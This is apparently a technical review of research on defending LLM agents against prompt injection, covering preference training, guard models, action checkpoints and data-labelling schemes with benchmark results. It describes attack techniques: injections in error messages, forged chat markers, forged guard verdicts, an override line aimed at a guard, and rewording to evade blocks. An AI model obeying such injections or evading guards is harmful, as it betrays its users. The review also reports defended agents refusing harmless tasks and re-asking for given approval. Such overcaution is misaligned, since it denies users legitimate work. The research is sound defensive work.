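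SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Each of its 30,000 examples has a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. In one example, the user asks for the contents of a file that includes an order to delete all files. The preferred answer declines to follow instructions found in a file, and the rejected answer carries out the deletion. The loss for each example is

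−log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the original model.

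The formula favours whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, and it doesn't measure whether the model can still use its tools. In the file example, the preferred answer never gives the user the contents of the file. An agent trained on many examples like this would learn to abstain, even though ignoring the injection and finishing the task would serve the user better.

### The cost to small agents

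Li and Zhao ran two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with and without this training on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. They also tested Meta SecAlign, a version Meta built on Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks contained no complete attacks, but the test software added an attack-like phrase to about 30% of the tool results. Each agent had ten steps to finish.

| Model | Training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
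|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |

Li and Zhao divide the damage into three "biases". One of these, agent incompetence, is failure at the first step. Models with StruQ or SecAlign training failed there on 47% to 77% of tasks, compared with 2% to 3% for the original models. No injection could have caused these failures, because the agent had read only its system prompt and the user's request. StruQ models mostly wrote malformed tool calls, while SecAlign models refused. One SecAlign agent, asked to find a report in a folder, replied that it could not access files, although its prompt listed the file tools.

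Cascade amplification then follows, in which the surrounding software treats a refusal as an error and prompts the model again, the model refuses again, and the run uses up its ten steps. SecAlign raised the share of runs that timed out from 13.4% to 36.1% on Llama and from 49.5% to 99.0% on Mistral. The software causes some of this waste, since a system designed for abstention would accept the first refusal and report it to the user. Some runs also recovered from early failures. StruQ-trained Llama failed its first step on 77.3% of tasks but completed 80.4%, so it must have recovered on at least 57.7% of all tasks.

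Trigger bias is a reaction to particular words. Li and Zhao collected 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "bypass" or "override". The original Llama refused none of them, the StruQ version refused 43 and the SecAlign version refused 15. Of SecAlign's 15 refusals, 14 were of the 31 texts about security.

Li and Zhao attribute all three biases to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a superficial feature that happens to predict the right answer in training. If most training examples containing "override" are attacks, the model can reduce its loss by reacting to the word, without learning what makes an instruction illegitimate. This explanation fits the refused documents well but is less convincing for the first-step failures, since the agent had not yet read any outside text. A simpler possibility is that a small model lost some of its ability to write tool calls while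 being trained on something else, especially under StruQ. Li and Zhao did check that StruQ's tags were not merely interfering with the software that reads the calls.

Li and Zhao also report that defended models refuse fewer attacks, but the evidence is weak. On a set of 289 adversarial prompts, the refusal rate fell from 82.7% for the original Llama to 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. But Li and Zhao had chosen 160 of those prompts, or 55% of the set, because original models refused them and defended models complied. The refusal rate fell by 45 and 56 percentage points, so this selection could account for most or all of the effect. Li and Zhao say the set shows what kinds of failure occur rather than how well the defences perform overall. Many of the prompts are also disguised harmful requests rather than instructions planted in tool results.

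### Can training avoid the cost?

Meta SecAlign also uses DPO, and it completed almost as many tasks as the original Llama-3-8B. Preference training therefore doesn't inherently make agents complete fewer tasks. Whether it does probably depends on the examples and on how the training handles tool use. Li and Zhao expect their findings to apply to larger models, but they tested no models with more than 8 billion parameters.

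Meta SecAlign has a separate message role for untrusted text. An agent's software knows which text came from a tool, so it can mark all of it as untrusted, malicious or not. Li and Zhao call the role circular because someone would have to identify the attack before marking it, but that objection seems wrong for an agent. When they marked all the tool text in a further experiment, the agent completed 89.7% of tasks. About a quarter of the tasks contained attack-like phrases, and the model never refused or mentioned one.

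Li and Zhao count this silence as a failure to defend, but an agent that ignores an injection and finishes the task is also silent. They do not report whether the model obeyed any of the phrases.

Newer methods train agents in conditions closer to their real work. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents against adaptive injections in a world model, which simulates how web pages respond to the agent. Li and Zhao propose training on entire runs, with the heaviest penalties for mistakes in the earliest steps and a reward for every valid tool call, but they have not tested this.

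Any method that claims to avoid the cost should face injections in several places and several wordings, because both can change the result enormously. Fu and colleagues put exactly the same malicious text in three places and told the agent to read it each time:

| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
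| An error message answering the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Sonnet 4.5 would have appeared nearly immune in a test that planted injections only in documents. Coding agents have to act on error messages to do their job, so a model that has learned not to trust instructions in documents may still follow instructions in an error message.

Wording had a similar effect on Codex and Claude Code, the coding products of OpenAI and Anthropic. The ten attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code, well below the rates for the same models in a plain research setup. Both products blocked every attempt at two of the attacks, a permission change and the addition of a login key. When Fu and colleagues replaced the explicit commands with vaguer descriptions of the same actions, these two attacks succeeded in 33% to 47% of runs. This looks like the shortcut that Li and Zhao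 describe, though Fu and colleagues did not examine why the rewording worked.

### Do models already hesitate over destructive actions?

Models may be careful about the worst actions without a special prompt. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports some signs of this. Rashidi tested an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, in 20 scenarios, four each for leaking calendar data, redirecting emails, leaking files, changing permissions and deleting data. Each scenario had a user's request and a planned sequence of three tool calls, and Rashidi put an injection in the result of one call at a time.

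Injections in the first tool result succeeded in 60% of scenarios, compared with 20% in the second and 10% in the third. The decline came largely from agents that finished the task before reaching the injection. In 5 of the 20 scenarios, the injection failed at every position. Two of these were deletions, two involved permissions or privileged access, and one was a secret copy of an email. Rashidi suggests that safety training suppresses destructive and high-privilege actions more reliably than it suppresses leaks.

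The samples are too small to show that vulnerability differs between types of scenario. Injections succeeded in at least one position in 11 of the 12 scenarios about leaking or redirecting data, and in 4 of the 8 about permissions or deletion. If both groups were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in nine. For deletion alone, injections succeeded in two of four scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 85%.

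Other details also count against the idea. In two of the five scenarios, the agent called no tools when the injection was in the first result, so it never read the injection and can't be said to have resisted it. When Rashidi reworded the injections, three of the four deletion attacks succeeded under two of the new wordings, so the agent was hijacked in at least one of the "never hijacked" scenarios. Under a third, plain wording, deletion was the most vulnerable category, with two successful attacks compared with one or none in each of the others.

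Alternatively, Rashidi suggests that the injections that failed did so because they asked for something far removed from the user's task, such as secretly copying a thank-you email to a stranger, whereas forwarding a financial report is a small step from finding and summarising it. If he is right, an attacker could get a destructive action through by attaching it to a task in which it looks natural.

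The deletion attack in Fu and colleagues' study fits that account. An instruction to delete the agent's activity records, presented as part of a repair, succeeded in all 300 trials across five models and four programming languages, and in every trial on Codex and Claude Code. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's tests of direct attacks without refusal rules, GPT-oss carried out an unauthorised change, such as deleting a user, in all ten trials, but never fetched the private user records. When the same kind of change returned an empty response, it refused every time.

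Rashidi's second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never followed an injection. With the injection in the first tool result, it called at least one tool in 11 of the 20 scenarios and resisted in all 11. It called no tools in the other nine, and it also called none in nine scenarios when there was no attack. The nine attacked runs without tool calls included all four in which the user asked for something to be deleted. In those four, Haiku declined, said it lacked permission or suggested doing it by hand. It had not read the injection, so these were false stops, but they count as successful defences in the ASR.

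## Does a separate guard model that halts the agent work better?

A developer can add a guard model without changing the agent's prompt or training, so the agent keeps its skill with tools. In tests, guards built for web pages have blocked far more attacks than warnings in the prompt did. These guards also interrupt harmless tasks, sometimes very often.

### How WebAgentGuard works

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, describe a guard that runs alongside a web agent and checks every page the agent visits. Each step goes as follows:

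1. The software takes a screenshot of the page and extracts the displayed text from its HTML. It sends both, with the user's request, to the agent and to the guard.
2. The agent chooses its next action. Meanwhile, the guard writes out some reasoning and ends with a verdict on whether the page contains an injection.
3. If the verdict is no, the action goes ahead.
4. If the verdict is yes, the software asks the user. The action goes ahead if the user authorises it, and otherwise the task ends.

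If the guard allows a step, the action runs. If the guard rejects the step, it defers to the user, who can authorise the action. If the user doesn't, the guard abstains and the task ends. The defence therefore depends heavily on how well users judge rejected actions.

The guard runs at the same time as the agent, so it evaluates the page without access to the action that it allows or rejects. If the kettle's reviews contain the gift-card line, the guard should reject the step even when the agent has ignored the line and is about to add the right kettle to the basket.

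Chen and colleagues trained the guard on synthetic pages. GPT-5 wrote 20 pages on each of 164 topics, in 230 visual styles. The team made attacked versions by inserting instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests to chatbots, at random places in the HTML. They first fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,921 examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning on another 3,454 examples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the required format and 0 otherwise.

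An Alpaca instruction inserted at random into a page about dentistry is unrelated to the rest of the page. A guard could score well on such data by flagging text that is off-topic or reads like an instruction. Those shortcuts would be less reliable in practice, because real attackers can make their text fit the page and benign pages often contain instructions.

### What it catches and what it interrupts

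On 1,000 held-out pages from the same generator, the larger model caught 98.4% of injections and raised no false alarms. It did worse on unfamiliar material. When Chen and colleagues placed pop-up attacks on popular websites, it caught 90.2%, and its reported scores imply that it flagged about 8% of the clean pages. It caught 87.6% of the attacks in VPI-Bench, whose injections are visible on the screen, and 93.7% in EIA, a set of attacks that try to extract private data.

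The guard nevertheless stopped nearly all attacks when it ran beside real agents. On VPI-Bench's Amazon, Booking and BBC pages, attacks succeeded in 84% to 97% of runs against an agent using Gemini 2.0 Pro. A defensive system prompt barely changed these rates, while the larger guard reduced them to zero. With an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacks succeeded in 17% to 37% of runs without the guard and at most 1.7% with it.

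*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, also reports results for messaging and email pages. Attacks on those pages still succeeded in 8% to 13% of runs with the larger guard in place. This weakness matters because strangers can write to anyone's inbox, and an inbox holds a lot of private information.

Both papers measured the effect on harmless work using WebArena, a set of everyday web tasks. Chen and colleagues tested only the shopping and map tasks and describe the loss of completed tasks as slight. The loss was larger for shopping, where tasks take more steps. Chen and colleagues recovered part of the loss by assuming that the user confirms a harmless page the first time the guard flags it.

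Cao and colleagues found a more serious problem when they ran 802 tasks across six kinds of site. With an agent using GPT-4o, the larger guard flagged 13.1% of 7,605 harmless steps, and completion of benign tasks fell by 7.9 percentage points. With Gemini 3 Flash, it fell by 11.5 points. The worst site was a Reddit-style forum, where the guard flagged about a fifth of all steps, probably because people on forums often tell each other what to do.

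The two papers also differ on whether the guard is faster than the agent. If it is slower, the agent has to wait. Chen and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per page for the larger guard, compared with at least 5.4 seconds for the agents. Cao and colleagues measured 10.0 seconds on WebArena, about twice as long as the GPT-4o agent took.

### Training on harder pages

One way to reduce false alarms is to train the guard on harmless pages that resemble attacked ones, as Zhang and colleagues did for BrowseSafe's detector. Ordinary web pages contain hidden form fields, code comments and invisible text for screen readers, all of which can also hide an injection. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 detection models, and average accuracy was 90.2% on pages without these harmless lookalikes and 81.2% on pages with three. They therefore put lookalikes in both the clean and the attacked pages of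 their training set, which has about 11,000 examples.

The resulting detector, a fine-tuned open model with 30 billion parameters, caught 84.1% of injections. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, although its reported scores imply about 1.7% on the test pages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, fell from about 0.90 to 0.79 when the training data left out the kinds of places where the test injections appeared.

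BrowseSafe's detector catches 84% of attacks on its developers' benchmark, but Cao and colleagues found that it caught only 19.4% of the attacks in their own test set. This is partly because the detector reads only text, and their set includes attacks that appear only in the screenshot. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust any single detection rate, including those of WARD, the guard that Cao and colleagues went on to build.

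WARD's training data has about 177,600 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms. For each page, a model wrote both a malicious text and a harmless one and put them in the same kind of place, such as a banner, a comment or a product description. The guard can't separate these by noticing that a page has an extra banner, so it has to learn what the banner asks for. Cao and colleagues then trained the guard against attacks on itself, in two further stages:

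- They added text aimed at the guard to 10,500 attacked pages and trained on these together with 10,500 clean ones.
- They set another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write injections that the current guard would miss. This attacker could see the guard's reasoning and a memory of what had worked before, and it had up to five attempts per page. A validator discarded texts that were no longer real attacks. The guard then trained on the injections that had got past it, and the cycle ran three times.

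On WebArena, WARD's finished guards flagged about 0.25% of harmless steps with the GPT-4o agent and reduced benign completion by less than half a percentage point. They caught over 99% of attacks in WARD's own test set and all or nearly all attacks in four others. The guards have 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters and take under 2.5 seconds per page, so a small guard need not raise as many false alarms as WebAgentGuard does. All these figures come from WARD's developers.

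### How false alarms add up

An agent may visit dozens of pages in one task, and a guard that halts the task at the first alarm must classify every page correctly. If the guard flags each harmless page independently with probability *f*, it halts a harmless task of *n* pages with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For *f* = 1% and *n* = 20, this is about 18%.

Splitting a page into chunks also increases false alarms. BrowseSafe checks each chunk of a long page separately and blocks the whole page if it flags any of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk, it would block about 5% of harmless pages that have five chunks.

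In practice, false alarms aren't independent. If they were, WebAgentGuard's 13.1% false alarm rate would have interrupted roughly three quarters of WebArena tasks, which took about 9.5 steps on average, but completion fell by only 7.9 points. The agent would presumably have failed some of the interrupted tasks anyway. False alarms also probably cluster on particular sites. A guard that always flags one site in a hundred, and never any other, interrupts only 1% of single-site tasks but makes the agent useless on the flagged sites.

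### Why most alarms are false

Another problem is that most of a guard's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection, and a guard catches 84.1% of injections and flags 1% of clean pages. Out of a million pages, it would flag 841 of the 1,000 that contain injections and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 7.8% of its 10,831 alarms would be real.

If a share π of pages is attacked, and the guard catches a share *R* of the attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean pages, then its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is π*R*/(π*R* + (1 − π)*f*). Precision therefore falls as attacks become rarer. Benchmarks don't show this drop because about half of their pages contain attacks. BrowseSafe's reported precision, for example, was 97.8%.

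The table shows both calculations for the three guards. The rate of one page in 1,000 is an illustration, since nobody has established the true rate.

| Guard | Harmless pages flagged | Harmless 20-page tasks interrupted | Attacks caught | Real alarms, if 1 page in 1,000 is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD (2 billion parameters) | 0.25% | 4.9% | 99.7% | 29% |
| BrowseSafe (at its 1% target) | 1% | 18% | 84.1% | 7.8% |
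| WebAgentGuard (8 billion parameters) | 13.1% | 94% | 85.2% | 0.6% |

BrowseSafe's figures come from its own benchmark, and the others from Cao and colleagues' tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

A guard can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the kettle example, stopping is better than buying when the chance of a hijack is above 1%. If the agent obeyed every injection it read, the chance of a hijack after a BrowseSafe alarm would be 7.8%, so it should stop. If it obeyed only one injection in ten, the chance would be about 0.8%, and buying the kettle would be better than stopping, though asking a user who catches half of all hijacks would be better still. So the more resistant the agent is to injections, the weaker the case for ending a task because of an alarm about the page.

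### What happens after an alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. WebAgentGuard's rule ends the whole task unless a person intervenes. Zhang and colleagues replace the flagged page with a notice that the system blocked it, so the agent can try another source and tell the user. The notice leaves out the details of the attack, partly so that attackers can't use the agent's replies to improve their text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system with this gentler response could accept a false-alarm rate of 5% or even 10% and catch more attacks.

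Deleting flagged text works badly. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) studies injections that forge the markers around a user's request, so that planted text looks as if the user wrote it. Forging these markers raised average attack success on AgentDojo from 5.2% to 32.1%. Two off-the-shelf detectors, one open and one commercial, reduced attack success but also severely reduced the number of user tasks the agents completed. The open detector raised many false alarms and often left the agent with blank tool outputs. Chang and colleagues blame the deletion as well as the error rate, because a single flag removed everything the tool had returned, including the information the agent needed.

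The detectors also seemed to react mainly to the forged markers. A persuasive fake conversation written as plain text got past the detectors more often than the same conversation with the markers added, even though the markers generally made attacks on undefended agents more effective.

### Judging the action against the user's goal

A guard can also compare what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) built a guard that checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goals, whether or not it looks harmful.

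Task Shield uses an LLM to extract a list of goals from the user's messages. It then extracts every instruction from the agent's messages and the tools' outputs, and scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each goal. It treats an instruction as misaligned if its scores add up to zero. Intermediate steps can still score well. For example, looking up which meeting rooms are free contributes to booking one.

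In the kettle case, buying a gift card should score zero. If the agent proposes it anyway, Task Shield blocks the call, explains the problem and reminds the agent of the user's goals. The agent can then buy the kettle. When the misaligned instruction is in a tool's output, Task Shield passes on the full output with a warning attached. A false alarm therefore usually leads to another attempt instead of ending the task.

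Jia and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack that presents the injection as an important message from the user. They compared it with several other defences, including a detector that classifies what the tools return:

| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed during attacks | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.69% | 50.08% | 69.07% |
| Detector | 7.95% | 21.14% | 41.24% |
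| Task Shield | 2.07% | 69.79% | 73.20% |

The detector stopped most attacks but made the agent fail many ordinary tasks. Task Shield stopped more attacks, and the agent completed more tasks under attack with it than with no defence. The agent also appeared to complete more tasks when there was no attack, but the difference was four tasks out of 97 in a single trial, which could easily be chance. Task Shield also ran GPT-4o on every message and gave the agent feedback, so the comparison doesn't show that judging actions is itself better than judging pages.

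These results cover one benchmark, one family of models and three fixed kinds of attack, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks might defeat the method. *ChatInject* provided a stronger attack on the same benchmark a year later, but Chang and colleagues did not test it against Task Shield. The 2.07% figure is therefore best read as Task Shield's performance against attacks that were not designed to defeat it.

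Because any score above zero is enough, an attacker who knows the scoring rule might write a review claiming that the gift card unlocks a discount on the kettle. A vague request makes the attack even easier. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to complete everything on a to-do list. If an outsider can add an entry to that list, the agent would be following the user's request by carrying it out.

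### Can the same text fool the guard and the agent?

A guard adds the most protection when it fails on different texts from the agent. Suppose an agent obeys 5% of injections and a guard misses 16%. If these failures are independent, 0.8% of injections succeed. If the guard misses every injection that the agent obeys, 5% succeed, the same as with no guard. An attacker therefore has an incentive to look for texts that fool both. Task Shield may be especially vulnerable to such texts, since the same model served as both agent and guard in Jia and colleagues' tests.

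WebAgentGuard's mistakes show how this can happen. In one case, a user wanted affordable glasses, and the page told the agent to download a script for finding low prices. The guard's reasoning treated the script as supporting the user's request, and the guard allowed the page. Chen and colleagues report that in such failures the guard first identified the injected instruction, but its later reasoning led to the wrong verdict. A claim that the instruction helps the user can mislead an agent in the same way.

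An attacker can also address the guard directly. Chen and colleagues added a line telling the guard to ignore its instructions and report a clean page. Detection hardly fell, and on VPI-Bench it rose to 100%, presumably because the line was itself an obvious injection. Cao and colleagues took a subtler approach, planting a forged "benign" verdict in the format the guard uses for its own answers. When they put this verdict in the HTML, the share of attacks in their test set that WebAgentGuard's larger model caught fell from 85.2% to 22.9%.

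WARD was vulnerable too before its second stage of training, and forged verdicts cut the smaller model's detection rate on EIA to 35.2%. After that stage, both WARD models caught every attack that used forged verdicts, including ones with wording they had not seen in training. These tests recorded only the guard's verdict, so they don't show how often the agent would have obeyed a page with so much added text. The attacker also has to know the guard's output format, which is easy to find for a published model but harder for a private one.

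Against an attacker who could revise each injection up to ten times, between 3.1% and 5.6% of WARD's test cases eventually ended in a miss, depending on the size of the model. Without the final stage of training, the figure for the smaller model was 28.75%. The attacker in this test was the same model, working in the same way, as the one WARD had trained against. Cao and colleagues therefore also used an attack method from another research group, with GPT-5.1 rewriting injections for tasks such as summarising documents and writing code. It succeeded in about 3% of cases against WARD and in 92% against two older defences. (Zhang and colleagues have since added attacks that adapt to a detector's feedback to their own benchmark, in *BrowseSafe++*.)

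*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection usually makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling out any class of attack, and that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account. A 3% failure rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but by this standard it is too high for such an agent. WARD's developers say it may entirely miss one class of attack, in which the attacker alters a page's pixels too slightly for a person to notice and there is no text for the guard to read. They consider this attack less practical because the attacker needs access to the agent's model or a similar one and has to tune the changes for each page.

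## Which actions should need approval, and what enforces the rule?

A guard model helps only when it recognises an attack. A rule in ordinary software can hold an action for approval without detecting an attack, based on the type of action, such as a payment, or on whether the action relies on data from an outsider. Which actions the rule holds determines how often the agent interrupts its user.

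### Three checks around a tool call

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian build their three kinds of pause into the software that executes an agent's tool calls. For each tool, the developer specifies which fields a call must contain, whether it needs the user's confirmation, and which records should change afterwards. A wrapper around the tool applies these rules to every call.

In their running example, a user tells a human-resources agent to give Sarah a 500-dollar bonus.

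1. **Missing field.** The payment tool requires an employee number, an amount and a reason. The company has two Sarahs and the user gave no reason, so the wrapper blocks the call and returns an error naming both gaps. The recovery is a clarifying question.
2. **Missing authorisation.** Once the fields are complete, a separate model (GPT-4o) searches the conversation for explicit approval of the payment. It finds none, and the wrapper blocks the call again. The recovery is a handoff, in which a person decides.
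3. **Unconfirmed state.** After the payment, the wrapper looks for a new entry in the ledger, up to five times at half-second intervals. This limited checking is itself the recovery, and if no entry appears, the agent receives a warning.

In the kettle case, only the authorisation check would stop the gift card purchase. A check for missing fields could pass, because the review can supply an amount and an address. The state check would pass because the purchase would appear in the user's account as expected, and it runs after the action, which is too late for a payment that nobody can reverse.

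### What the checkpoints achieved

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian adapted four published benchmarks into 24 scenarios about staff records and servers, then had a model paraphrase each one five times, for a total of 144. Of these, 120 were hazardous, meaning the agent should block or pause. In the other 24, the user had supplied whatever was missing, so the agent should act.

The experiment covered seven models in three conditions. The baseline prompt told the agent to proceed efficiently and not delay. The cautious prompt asked it to avoid guessing unclear details and to try to make sure the user wanted any sensitive operation. The third condition added the checkpoints.

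| Model | Hazards blocked: baseline / prompt / checkpoints | Authorised actions completed: baseline / prompt / checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 83.3% / 90.0% | 79.2% / 4.2% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 77.5% / 90.0% | 70.8% / 79.2% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 63.3% / 87.5% | 91.7% / 83.3% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% / 75.8% / 90.8% | 25.0% / 4.2% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 75.8% / 90.0% | 29.2% / 8.3% / 79.2% |
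| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 81.7% / 90.8% | 45.8% / 62.5% / 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 77.5% / 88.3% | 54.2% / 66.7% / 83.3% |

Although the cautious prompt was mild, it cut the number of authorised actions GPT-4o completed from 19 of 24 to one. The model kept requesting confirmation that the user had already given. But GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models completed more authorised actions with the same prompt, so a developer could not have predicted its effect without testing it.

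With checkpoints, the agents blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazards and completed 75% to 92% of authorised actions. The checkpoints plausibly explain the blocking. Six of the seven models completed more authorised actions than at baseline, but the checkpoints can't have caused that improvement because they can only stop calls. The prompt in the checkpoint condition also told the agent to go ahead without asking again if the user had already approved. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian did not test this instruction without the checkpoints, so its separate effect is unknown. The scoring also differed, because a GPT-4o judge read the agent's final message in the first two conditions, while the wrapper's own records settled most cases in the third.

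The checkpoints may have indirectly helped agents complete tasks, because telling an agent to stop double-checking is much less risky when software verifies the approval than when nothing else would catch a mistake.

The checkpoints missed between 11 and 15 of the 120 hazards, depending on the model. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute these misses to agents that declined on their own without calling a tool, so the wrapper never ran. If they are right, the misses were mostly harmless, because an agent that calls no tool pays no bonus. But such refusals leave no structured record of what the agent declined or why.

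Almost none of the paper's 120 hazard scenarios were attacks. It counts 36 with a missing field, 54 with missing authorisation and 24 with an unconfirmed state. The other six are probably the versions of one scenario labelled as prompt injection, in which the user asks for a server restart and appends a command that would delete every file. Even there, the hostile text comes from the user, not from something the agent read. The results are therefore evidence about vague and unauthorised requests, not about prompt injection.

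### Is the authorisation check isolated from the attacker?

The paper argues that the model judging authorisation should receive only the user's raw message and answer one narrow question, so text that fools the agent never reaches that model. In the experiments, however, the guard received the full conversation history, except the agent's reasoning and system prompt, and searched all of it for approval.

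Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian don't specify whether this history included what the tools returned. If it did, a review claiming that the account holder had confirmed the order would reach the guard directly. If it didn't, the agent could still repeat the claim in its own messages, as Operator did when it told its user that he had requested the survey. The check that matters most for prompt injection is the only one of the three that relies on a language model's reading of text, and an attacker may have written part of that text.

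The guard should see the agent's question as well as the user's reply, because people often approve things by just typing "yes". But the agent writes the question, so a hijacked agent could ask whether to complete the order and then treat the answer as approval for the gift card. Software can avoid this by displaying the exact call, including the recipient and the amount, and tying the user's click to that call alone, so that no model has to interpret the conversation.

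### Labels that follow the data

A rule that holds payments for approval also holds purchases the user asked for. Information-flow control is meant to distinguish these from payments caused by an injection by recording where data came from. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies this old idea from computer security to agents.

Every piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

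label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

where ⊔ picks the more restrictive of the two, so T ⊔ U = U. The agent's context has a label as well. Once a review enters it, the context becomes untrusted, and so does every later decision made from it. A second label records who may read the data.

The software checks these labels before each tool call. Calls that it classes as harmless always go ahead. For the others, Kolluri and colleagues use two rules:

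- A consequential action may go ahead if the agent chose it in a trusted context, using trusted values for the parameters that matter.
- An action that sends data out may go ahead if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

If a call breaks the rule for its tool, the software blocks it or asks the user to approve it. The attacker cannot prevent this by rewording the review, because the label depends only on where the text came from.

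In the simplest version, though, the agent reads the reviews, its context becomes untrusted, and the software holds the kettle purchase for approval along with the gift card purchase. FIDES, an earlier system that Kolluri and colleagues build on, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, which sees only a placeholder, such as the name of a variable containing the review. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a second, quarantined model answer a question about it and store the answer in another variable. It can thus give the user a summary of the reviews without reading them. If the planning model needs the text to decide what to do next, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted for the rest of the task.

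Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, has access to the labels and rules, and must write a plan justifying any decision to open a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, an agent that simply reads the email needs ten approvals, while one that gets the email endorsed needs only one.

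But endorsement makes each mistake more serious. If an attacker has slipped an extra item into the list and the user doesn't notice it, the agent can carry it out without asking again. Individual approvals would have given the user a second chance to catch it.

### Counting the interruptions

Earlier papers on label-based defences reported that agents completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues think this comparison was unfair because it compared an agent that could never break a rule with an undefended one that could do anything, whereas real products ask permission before consequential actions. They propose measuring autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent can safely take without approval.

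For a run τ, let *v*(τ) be the number of tool calls that break a rule and so need approval. The task completion rate at *k*, or TCR@*k*, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*. The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of *v*(τ) over all completed tasks. TCR@0 is the rate for an agent that abstains whenever a rule forbids an action, and TCR@∞ is the rate for an agent that defers to a user who always approves.

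The table gives averages over five runs of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, for the oldest and newest models in the main comparison.

| Model | Agent | Tasks completed with no requests | Tasks completed with unlimited requests | Requests during completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Asks before every consequential action | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Labels only | 38.4% | 72.2% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
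| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Labels only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action interrupted the user in about half of the tasks it completed. Prudentia interrupted the user in about one in eleven of the tasks it completed, and it completed slightly more tasks overall. Labels alone reduced approval requests by about a fifth without changing what the agent did.

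Prudentia needed fewer requests than the alternatives with GPT-5, o3-mini and o4-mini. Kolluri and colleagues say this holds consistently, but with GPT-4o it needed three times as many requests as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without any. Planning around the rules seems to require a capable model. It also requires more computation. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with o4-mini, the average input grew from about 5,400 tokens with FIDES to about 31,900 with Prudentia, although most of those were cached and so took less computation to process.

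The load excludes requests made during tasks the agent failed, because Kolluri and colleagues expect a user to notice the lack of progress and give up. They observed that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting actions that broke the rules, so a real user would see more requests than the table shows. Failing more tasks can also lower an agent's load, which may account for part of FIDES's low figure with GPT-4o.

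These runs also contained no attacks. For attacked runs, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person reviews each request and stops every malicious action, so no attack on AgentDojo can succeed against any of the four agents. The figures show how much reviewing each agent requires, but they don't measure how well the person does it.

### Labels on web pages

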